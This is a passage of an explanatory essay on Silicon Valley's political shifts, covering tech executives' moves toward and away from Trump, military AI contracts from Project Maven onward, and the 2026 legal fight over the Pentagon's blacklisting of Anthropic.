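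Krugman's *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, written six months into Trump's second term, puts more weight on pride. The economist argues that Biden's officials tried to treat technology as an ordinary industry, which outraged leaders who saw themselves as special. He also disputes Andreessen's story about radical universities. Researchers at Brookings found that confidence in technology companies had collapsed in every age, education and party group they looked at, which college radicals can hardly have caused.

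In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) points out that most of the firm's political money had gone to a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Public Citizen looks at what companies received afterwards, such as weaker enforcement of the law against them and an executive order meant to block state AI rules.

### How to tell principle from interest

Andreessen and his critics agree that he endorsed Trump to protect his business interests. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the two founders as saying that "the future of our business" was at stake. Andreessen and his critics still disagree about whether these investors would have objected to the same policies if their own money had been safe.

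The timing of Andreessen's break with the Democrats is consistent with either self-interest or principle. He complained about events in 2013, stayed with the party in 2016, and left after a threat to his wealth, which fits the critics' explanation. But Biden also regulated the industry more than Obama had, so someone who opposed regulation on principle would have left at about the same time.

A better comparison is with investors who had the same financial interests but did not move right. If poor returns and a proposed tax were enough to turn someone Republican, nearly all venture capitalists would have moved by 2024, but they had not. Financial interest may have been necessary, but something else, perhaps temperament or friends, must have separated those who moved from those who didn't.

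Andreessen's complaints about antitrust slightly support the critics' view. He attacked Biden for protecting big companies and also for stopping those companies from buying start-ups. A belief in competition would explain only the first complaint, but an investor has reason to make both, because he is paid when Google or Meta buys a company he owns. Andreessen could reply that more people will start companies if they can sell them, which is a real principle but also serves his financial interests.

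Nobody seems to have asked the tech right a question like Broockman and colleagues' about florists' prices, but we could watch what its members do when Trump acts against their stated principles. *The Little Tech Agenda* calls for more high-skilled immigration and credits public investment in science for America's lead in technology. Krugman notes that the administration slashed science funding within six months. If Andreessen and Horowitz fought those cuts as hard as they had fought Gensler, it would be difficult to accuse them of acting only for profit.

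Trump's two withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement allow a fairly clean comparison of how the heads of the big companies behaved, because the policy and the president were the same. When he withdrew in 2017, Tim Cook of Apple, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk all criticised him. When he did it again in 2025, Public Citizen reports, they said nothing. By then their companies needed far more electricity for AI and had more to lose from annoying the White House. Fear and greed would explain the silence equally well, and a new belief about the climate seems the least likely explanation.

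### After the midterms

On election day in November 2026, Musk told his followers to "Vote red today!" According to Passantino, he deleted the post hours later, once the scale of the Republican defeat was clear. On 18 November he told a *New York Times* conference, "I'm not MAGA", meaning Trump's Make America Great Again movement. He had once called himself "dark gothic MAGA" (McGreevy 2026, *Elon Musk says he is 'not MAGA,' in departure from past comments*).

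Musk described himself as "ideologically quite moderate" and said that he wanted checks and balances, with neither party controlling the White House and both houses of Congress (Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*). Four days before the midterms, he had warned that a Democratic sweep in 2028 could bring "the end of democracy".

Musk's spending doesn't fit the explanation well. Republicans had held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025, after an election in which he spent about $290 million on Trump's side, and he then spent even more trying to keep Congress Republican. His regret was also rather narrow. In Barrow (2026), *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election*, he complains about the return on his money, saying he feels "pretty foolish" about having spent so much and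 "not seeing much for it". He has dropped the MAGA label, but he did not name a policy on which he had changed his mind. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that Musk would still get a subpoena.

On 20 October, before the US midterm elections, Meta confirmed that Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, would leave in 2027. *Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan will leave the company in 2027* (Dina, 2026) reports that Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, replaced Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, in Meta's top policy job in January 2025, just before Trump returned to office. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Kaplan announced his departure just as forecasters expected a Democratic wave. Passantino treats the departure as one of the industry's gestures to the left.

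The backgrounds of the people taking over Kaplan's work make that doubtful. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, names four, three of them from Republican politics: Dina Powell McCormick, who served in Trump's first administration; C.J. Mahoney, a former Trump trade official; Tucker Bounds, once a spokesman for the Republican senator John McCain; and Brian Rice, a former aide to the Democrat John Kerry. Kaplan was also staying through the midterms and into the next year, which suggests Meta was in no hurry to remove him. Meta may simply have wanted people who could talk to both parties.

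The other signs were smaller. Kalshi, a company that runs a betting market on future events, ended its advisory arrangement with Donald Trump Jr. It cited his venture firm's investment in a rival, though the firm had made that investment in August. On election night, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". Passantino reads this as a signal to Democrats, but a Republican could also have agreed with it. Many other executives kept quiet, according to *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (Tangermann, 2026).

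### Karp's progressive products

Alex Karp of Palantir told *Politico* the week after the vote, "I've been a Democrat my whole life." He added that he came from a far-left environment and that Palantir's products are "essentially progressive". These claims are hard to reconcile with his record. As Zhang (2026) notes in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, Karp gave $1 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2024, then $1 million to the inauguration and an undisclosed sum to Trump's White House ballroom. He had also called the Democrats "totally irresponsible" and boasted that Palantir was "completely anti-woke".

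But Karp's claim to a left-wing past predates the election. In May 2026, six months before the vote, Dardari's *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* called the idea that Karp "is or was ever a leftist" false and dangerous. People must have been repeating that idea while Republicans still held Washington, when it could do him little good there. This is modest evidence that he described himself this way before he needed to.

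Karp's statements are hard to use as evidence in either direction. He praised Trump's side while Trump's officials were buying his software, and spoke warmly of progressives when Democrats were about to gain the power to investigate him. The timing gives equal reason to doubt both statements. Donations are normally better evidence than talk, but his could be an ordinary business expense for a billionaire whose company sells to the government. He might be a lifelong Democrat who flattered Trump, a convert who is now flattering Democrats, or a man without strong party loyalties.

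A voter registration record could confirm that he is a Democrat, but his far-left upbringing is mainly evidence of his parents' politics. Calling a product progressive could mean that it helps the poor or protects workers, which researchers could check. But the remarks that reporters quoted contain no position on taxes, labour law or the regulation of AI, so he has given almost nothing to test against the definition of "progressive" that fits American politics. He did say that he is willing to support a Democrat for president in 2028, and any donation he makes to one would be on the public record.

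## Military work: a test of the old identity

Military contracts are a good test of whether the technology industry has kept any of its old identities. The counterculture grew up opposing the Vietnam War. Libertarians distrust state power, which is concentrated in armies and intelligence agencies. Progressives disagree about defence spending, but most want limits on weapons and surveillance. A company with any of these identities should find some military work hard to accept. Refusing that work means giving up revenue, so a refusal is better evidence of a company's values than a public statement of them.

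A technology company that accepts military work may not have abandoned the industry's old identity, because the Pentagon paid for much of early Silicon Valley. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a company might refuse out of pacifism, distrust of the government or fear of bad publicity.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google quietly agreed to supply some of the technology. Other large technology companies had also wanted the contract, according to The Intercept (2019). Google's role became public in March 2018, and about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

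They also made a commercial argument, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent", according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that about a dozen people resigned and more than 700 academics signed their own letter against the contract. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty signed the employees' letter.

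On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew its Pentagon contract when it expired in 2019. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion by employees.

Six days later Google published a set of AI principles. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the company would refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who had signed an academics' letter, was unimpressed, pointing out in *An open letter to tell Google* (Casilli, 2018) that the company still meant to work with the military. The employees had stopped one contract and won a promise about weapons, but did not get Google out of defence.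 Palantir later took over much of the work on Maven.

### New rules and weaker employees

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words, saying it wanted to allow some national security work, but it still banned using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril on defences against drones.

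Meta also barred military use of Llama, its family of models that anyone could download. On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, Meta announced that American defence and intelligence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama.

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its pledge by deleting from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika said in explanation that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles.

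Google acted two weeks after Trump returned to office, which may explain the timing. But OpenAI and Meta changed their rules while Biden was president, and in October 2024 Biden ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. So someone could loosen a ban on military work and still be a Democrat in good standing.

By then employees were in a worse position to object. Meta cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022, and Google announced 12,000 cuts two months later. The 2018 letter's warning about talent had been a credible threat because Google engineers could easily find other jobs, and the layoffs made it much less credible.

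Dismissals made protest riskier as well. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some of those fired said they had only been watching. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to debate politics. The Benton Institute credits outspoken employees of earlier years with pushing through policies that became models for other American workplaces.

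### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was a willing supplier to the Pentagon when their dispute began. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

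Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department (Amodei 2026). He argues that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little,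 but an AI system could combine millions of them to work out where everyone in a city lives, works and worships, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without a human "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI is too unreliable to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon research ways to make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

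### The blacklisting

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

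Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted the company directly about the state of the talks.

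That same day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed providers.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the formal reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already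 told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the designation under that law and on the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

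Lin found for Anthropic on nearly everything. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment.

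The Pentagon's lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company and gave it security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

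Challenges under the second law, passed in 2018, go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. They did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

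Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work when needed. He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the argument that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model by saying that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes their behavior in training. On free speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

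Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception because the law lists it alongside words like "sabotage", and Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Both courts can be right about the laws, because the laws define the risk differently. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. Their conclusions about speech are harder to reconcile. Lin's seems more convincing for the announcements of 27 February, since a customer who only wanted another supplier had no need to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Katsas was reviewing a narrower order that kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

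Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban in Lin's court, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems. On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

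The administration is also divided over Anthropic. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency was using the company's new model, Mythos, by April. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Who took Anthropic's side

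Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, speaking for themselves, not their employers. In it, 38 people who worked at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood how AI could go catastrophically wrong. The OpenAI employees were helping a competitor whose contract their company had just moved to replace.

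In July Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told the site that employees of the leading AI companies still have considerable power because they are hard to replace. That may be true of a few hundred researchers, but one public resignation puts much less pressure on Google than 4,000 signatures did in 2018. Employees then were also demanding that their own company give up a contract, while most of the 2026 protest that reached the courts defended another company's right to set terms.

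Some groups from the libertarian side of the 1990s fights also supported Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute signed the same brief, along with the industry group Chamber of Progress. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also backed the company. The only outside brief in that court supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

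### The case for defence work

People who want technology companies to work for the military usually argue that somebody will build AI weapons and that democracies should do it first. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, compared the race to adopt AI to the race for "nuclear weapons in the 1940s". Amodei makes a similar case, writing of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "defeat our autocratic adversaries". He is proud that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks.

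This argument does not answer the objections of the Google employees who signed the 2018 letter, because people who think their government fights unjust wars will not want it to fight them more efficiently. It is a better reply to people who would rather leave the work to others, since Maven continued without Google.

Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that elected leaders should control the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and then "reserves control over lawful military uses".

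He has a point if a supplier wants to approve individual missions. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits, which no general would want to do during an attack. Amodei replies that the company has never tried to judge particular operations. When a contract sets a limit in advance, officers know exactly what they have bought and can buy something else if they dislike it.

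That answer holds only if the Pentagon can buy from another company. If every leading AI company insisted on the same two limits, a handful of executives would have decided a question of military policy that voters never asked them to decide. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so that danger was remote in this case.

### What explains each company's choice

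Google's employees came closest to the old politics in 2018. They petitioned, made demands and asked for an enforceable rule, using the methods of the New Left rather than those of the New Communalists. The company seems to have been protecting its ability to hire. It did not rule out other military work at the time, and it dropped its pledge on weapons once its staff had less power to punish it for doing so.

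OpenAI and Meta are harder to place politically. A libertarian company would have kept its distance from the military, but a centrist Democrat, a nationalist or a company that simply wanted the contracts could have made the same changes. We can infer little about their leaders' beliefs from these choices, but they do show that a rule against military work lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep it.

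Anthropic fits none of the three labels well, including Trump's. It sells AI for offensive cyber operations and supports partly autonomous weapons, so it is hardly countercultural. Its limit on surveillance would please a progressive or a libertarian, but the company also wants the government to control exports of advanced chips, which a strict libertarian would oppose. Its limit on weapons rests mostly on a judgement about engineering. Concern about AI being misused or making mistakes explains both limits better than party politics does.

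Self-interest might also explain Anthropic's refusal. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes the D.C. Circuit's April order, in which the judges noted evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store. But he refused after Hegseth had threatened in person to cut the company off, and Anthropic later estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars of 2026 revenue. Refusing was a strange risk to take if the company only wanted customers.

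## Lost: four explanations and the evidence for each

The claim that the technology industry has "lost" its identity can mean at least four different things. The same people may have changed their minds (conversion), different people may have taken over (replacement), the identity may never have been real (myth), or leaders may say whatever suits the party in power (opportunism). A change in a company's policy doesn't by itself show which explanation applies. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, for example, but nobody has shown that its leaders changed their minds about war.

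With perfect records, we could tell these explanations apart fairly easily.

| | Surveys | Donations | When power changes hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion | The same people answer differently from before | Former Democratic donors give to Republicans and keep doing so | They keep their new views |
| Replacement | Individuals answer as before, but newcomers differ from them | Old donors stay loyal while new names give to the other party | Few people move |
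| Myth | Old answers were never progressive | Gifts were always mixed or Republican | Leaders ask both parties for the same things |
| Opportunism | Private answers stay the same while public statements change | Gifts go to whoever has just won | Leaders move back |

More than one explanation can be right, even about one person.

### Did founders change their minds?

The obvious way to detect conversion is to ask the same founders the same questions twice, but nobody seems to have done this with the founders who answered the 2017 survey. The remaining evidence comes from a few famous people. Of these, only Musk and Palihapitiya clearly reversed themselves, and even they may have changed parties more than opinions.

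Several members of the tech right say that it was the Democrats who changed. The New York Review of Books quotes the investor Shervin Pishevar, who said in 2024 that the party he knew under Obama "doesn't exist anymore". Horowitz praised Obama for always being interested in what business had to say. Musk resented Biden for leaving him out of a 2021 White House meeting of electric car makers, reportedly because Tesla had fought unions. These complaints are partly about hurt feelings, and none requires a new opinion about policy. A founder with the typical views of 2017, liberal on gay marriage and income tax but hostile to regulation, could leave the Democrats once they took regulation seriously without changing any of those views.

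There is some evidence that running a business changes people's politics. Neil Malhotra, who helped run the 2017 survey, later studied ordinary business owners. *The Politics of Small Business Owners* (Malhotra, Margalit and Shi, 2025) used the records of a pandemic loan programme to find 701 owners, and compared them with 1,586 Americans who had never owned a business. On a 100-point scale of party loyalty, owners with employees were 17.7 points closer to the Republican end than non-owners. The gap was about 10 points after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar characteristics. Owners who employed only themselves were no more Republican than non-owners.

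Malhotra and colleagues made several comparisons that count against the explanation that conservatives are more likely to start businesses. Owners who had inherited or taken over a business were at least as Republican as those who had started one. Current owners leaned further right than former owners, although adjusting for background shrank the difference. The researchers also looked at more than 13,000 primary care doctors, who all have similar training. Those who practised alone, and so probably owned the practice, were 5 points more likely to register as Republicans, or 2.5 points after adjustments.

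The owners held much the same views on taxes as other people and were no more conservative on social questions, but they differed on regulation. Once the researchers accounted for that difference, the Republican lean among employers disappeared. In the survey, 31% of Republicans with employees mentioned regulation or the size of government when explaining their party in their own words, compared with 12% to 13% of other Republicans. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that dealing with rules as an employer moves people to the right.

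They stress that their research is mainly descriptive, and each comparison leaves some room for doubt. A doctor may open his own practice because he hates being supervised. People also pick up opinions from their party, so an owner may dislike regulation because he is a Republican, and not the other way round. Only 0.32% of the owners they invited are in the sample, although they weighted the answers to match the full list of loans.

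The technology founders of 2017 resembled the study's participants in disliking regulation without being conservative on taxes or social questions. Their companies typically had about 100 employees, well below the study's limit of 500. Earlier research cited by Malhotra and colleagues finds that the burden of regulation grows with a company until it has about 500 employees. The study's questions on regulation covered unions and firing, the topics on which founders were especially hostile. The study therefore adds to the hint from the Stanford students that founders learned to dislike unions by being employers.

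The study offers much less evidence about why anyone backed Trump. Many of the business owners in it work in consulting, farming and construction, and its breakdown by industry includes only seven owners of information technology businesses, four of them Republicans. The founders of 2017 had all the experience of employing people that the study describes, yet three quarters of them had supported Clinton. The timing doesn't fit either, because Musk and Andreessen had been employers since the 1990s. Most of the prominent members of the tech right were also venture capitalists, who leave hiring and paperwork to others.

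### A few executives or a new generation

Tim Wu argues that the change came from the top. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silicon Valley has gone from ‘think different’ to ‘Yes, sir’*, a reprint of his 2025 essay, he credits the most successful companies of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s to rebellious outsiders such as Jobs, Wozniak and Mitch Kapor, who he says liked money but cared more about building great products. He blames Thiel, Musk and Andreessen for replacing those values.

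Wu also explains how three men could affect so many others. He thinks standards erode when people can violate them without consequences, and Musk gained wealth and power by breaking with the old values. Facebook and Google had professed high ideals, and critics and prosecutors went after them anyway. Wu believes Zuckerberg and Bezos concluded that the ideals were "for suckers". If he is right, the leaders of the big companies changed their conduct because the incentives had changed, whatever they believed about taxes or abortion.

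But the three men he blames all got their start in the 1990s, one of the decades he admires, and he describes the young Andreessen as an underdog whom Microsoft crushed. His story is therefore about influence passing from some members of a generation to others, at least one of whom changed his views.

Mike Isaac, a *New York Times* reporter who has lived in the Bay Area for 20 years, makes a better case that actual newcomers changed the industry. In San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley’s ‘Hard Tech’ Tilts Towards San Francisco*, he describes young founders who have turned against globalism and politics at work, and start-ups that make armed drones, whereas an earlier generation made payment apps. He also reports that after the pandemic, companies cut moderators, marketers and diversity staff and hired AI specialists. That turnover could change a workforce's politics even if no employee's views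 changed.

Isaac concludes that the region is "no longer a political monoculture". He is a well-placed observer, but he is reporting impressions and does not count how many new founders think this way. He also treats "liberaltarian" views as part of a recent move to the right, although founders already held them in 2017, when most were Democrats.

Replacement can change the politics of business leaders. Steel found that it moved corporate America as a whole between 2001 and 2022, though to the left.

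### How Silicon Valley votes

The reply to Andreessen and others on the tech right is that they speak for almost nobody. In *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage*, John Markoff, who covered the valley for *The New York Times* for 29 years, and Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Google's home city, Mountain View, argue that the real valley is its hundreds of thousands of scientists, engineers, lawyers and other professionals, and that it "remains liberal to the core".

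Their main evidence is the 2024 vote in seven of the valley's richest towns. The table compares it with presidential results that The New York Review of Books reported for Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley. It also includes the official count from San Mateo County, just to the north, in *Statewide Special Election* (County of San Mateo, 2025), and the November 2026 results from KQED's *Santa Clara County* (2026). The last row comes from Ma's *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax* (2026).

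| Year | Place | Vote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980, 1984 | Santa Clara County | President | Republican |
| 1988 | Santa Clara County | President | Narrowly Democratic |
| 2020 | Santa Clara County | President | Over 72% for Biden |
| 2024 | Seven rich towns | President | 76.2% for Harris, 20.1% for Trump |
| 2025 | San Mateo County | New congressional districts that favoured Democrats | 76% in favour |
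| 2026 | Four House districts in and around Santa Clara County | US House | 72% to 78% for Democrats |
| 2026 | Santa Clara County | Tax on billionaires | 55% against (partial count) |

The area moved left between 1984 and 2020, which is the big change in these results. Any shift to the right since then has been small. But a swing of a few points towards Trump in 2024 could easily be missing from the table, because the rows cover different places and different kinds of election. The 2026 House races also took place in a very good year for Democrats.

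Many of these voters have no connection to technology. The most informative result about investors is from Atherton, often called the richest town in the United States, which voted 71% for Harris and 27% for Trump. Andreessen endorsed Trump that year and had put his Atherton house up for sale in the spring, before moving to Malibu. His neighbours' preference for Harris fits Wu's view that only a few people at the top shifted politically.

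Markoff and Siegel go further and say that the valley supports thoughtful regulation and fair taxation. A vote for Harris doesn't show that. Proposition 40, on the November 2026 ballot, is a better test of the tax claim. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. In the partial count that Ma reports, Santa Clara County rejected it by 55% to 45%, the same split as the whole state, although the county is considerably more Democratic. San Mateo County also rejected it, while San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, was 55% in favour.

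A voter could be progressive and still vote no. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, opposed the measure because he thought rich people would leave the state, and said he would support a national tax on billionaires instead. The state Democratic Party backed it, but San Francisco's local party voted 17 to 4 against it. Voters also heard far more from opponents, according to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026). Opponents put $378.4 million into defeating the measure and promoting rival ones, about $102 million of it from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, while supporters raised $33.5 million. When the Associated Press called the race six days after the vote, 52.8% of the votes counted statewide were against the measure.

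Silicon Valley's voters don't reject every tax. On the same day, 63% of voters in five Bay Area counties, including Santa Clara, approved a sales tax for public transport. But everyone pays a sales tax, so the result isn't evidence of support for redistribution. Santa Clara County's residents are reliably Democratic, but we can't assume they are also progressive on economic questions.

### An older Republican valley

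The early rows of the table count against the idea that the industry started on the left. The historian Margaret O'Mara, quoted in The New York Review of Books, says that despite the hype about countercultural computing, men "who'd grown rich in the Cold War economy" remained in charge. One of them was David Packard, the Republican co-founder of Hewlett-Packard.

These men also lobbied Washington successfully. In the late 1970s the American Electronics Association, a trade group, campaigned to lower the tax on capital gains, the profit from selling shares and other assets. Its representatives testified to Congress and found support in both parties. In 1978 Congress, which the Democrats controlled, cut the rate by almost half. A year later the industry persuaded the Labor Department to relax a rule that had kept pension funds out of venture capital. Venture capital firms managed about $2.5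 billion in 1977 and $12 billion by 1983. Ed Zschau, the entrepreneur who led the tax campaign, later represented the valley in Congress as a Republican.

In this account, Silicon Valley joined the Democrats only in the 1990s, when politicians like Bill Clinton flattered it and promised to govern for its benefit. That supports a weak version of the myth explanation, in which the industry's Democratic years were real but began only when the party promised to serve its interests. Founders and investors have also objected to taxes on capital for nearly fifty years. They campaigned against one during Jimmy Carter's presidency, denounced another during Joe Biden's, and paid to defeat a third in California.

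A stronger version, such as Becca Lewis's thesis that the industry's foundations were reactionary, fits the 1980s better than 2017. Most founders in the survey said they wanted to pay more income tax, and they had nothing to gain by telling a researcher that, so their progressive views on social questions and redistribution were probably sincere. Only their progressivism about regulation was a myth. The survey doesn't show what they thought of taxing wealth, which for a founder means taxing shares he may not want to sell. Ma reports fears that Proposition 40 could have forced some founders to sell controlling stakes in their companies.

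### Pleasing whoever governs

Opportunism fits the heads of the largest companies best. They gave to Trump's inauguration after he had won, and some executives softened their tone towards Democrats after the 2026 midterms. They also had a lot to gain. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists several decisions that helped companies in 2025. In April, the administration exempted Apple's products from its tariffs. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. In July, Trump relaxed a ban on selling advanced chips to China that had cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion in sales, and in December he lifted it. This doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, but anyone running Nvidia would have wanted to be on good terms with whoever was president.

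Opportunism is a less convincing explanation for the investors who endorsed Trump in July 2024, four months before the election. They could have been gambling, but a pure opportunist would have waited, as Zuckerberg and Pichai did, or donated to both sides, as Horowitz eventually did. In 2024, while Karp still called himself a Democrat, he told the *Financial Times* that he disliked the party's direction and asked, "how far can they go before I reconsider?"

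Employees have lost little of their progressive identity, at least as measured by party. Those who donated in 2024 still gave mostly to Democrats. The replacement Isaac describes may be changing the workforce, but it isn't yet clearly visible in the donations.

The existing data can't separate conversion from replacement among ordinary founders, or show that either has happened. Researchers could find out by asking the 2017 survey questions again, both to the roughly 600 founders who answered them then and to people who have started companies since ChatGPT came out. If the 2017 founders gave the same answers as before and the newer founders gave more conservative ones, replacement would be the better explanation.

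Musk's motives are harder to judge. Either a sincere convert or an opportunist could have spent what he did in 2024 and dropped the MAGA label after a defeat. The next two years may not settle the question, because Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president, giving anyone who wants favours reasons to please both. Continuing to fund a cause after it had stopped being useful to him would be better evidence of belief.

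### From outsider to incumbent

The industry has also become mainstream, which is a separate change. All four explanations concern what people believe or say, but a company can go from outsider to incumbent without anyone in it changing their beliefs.

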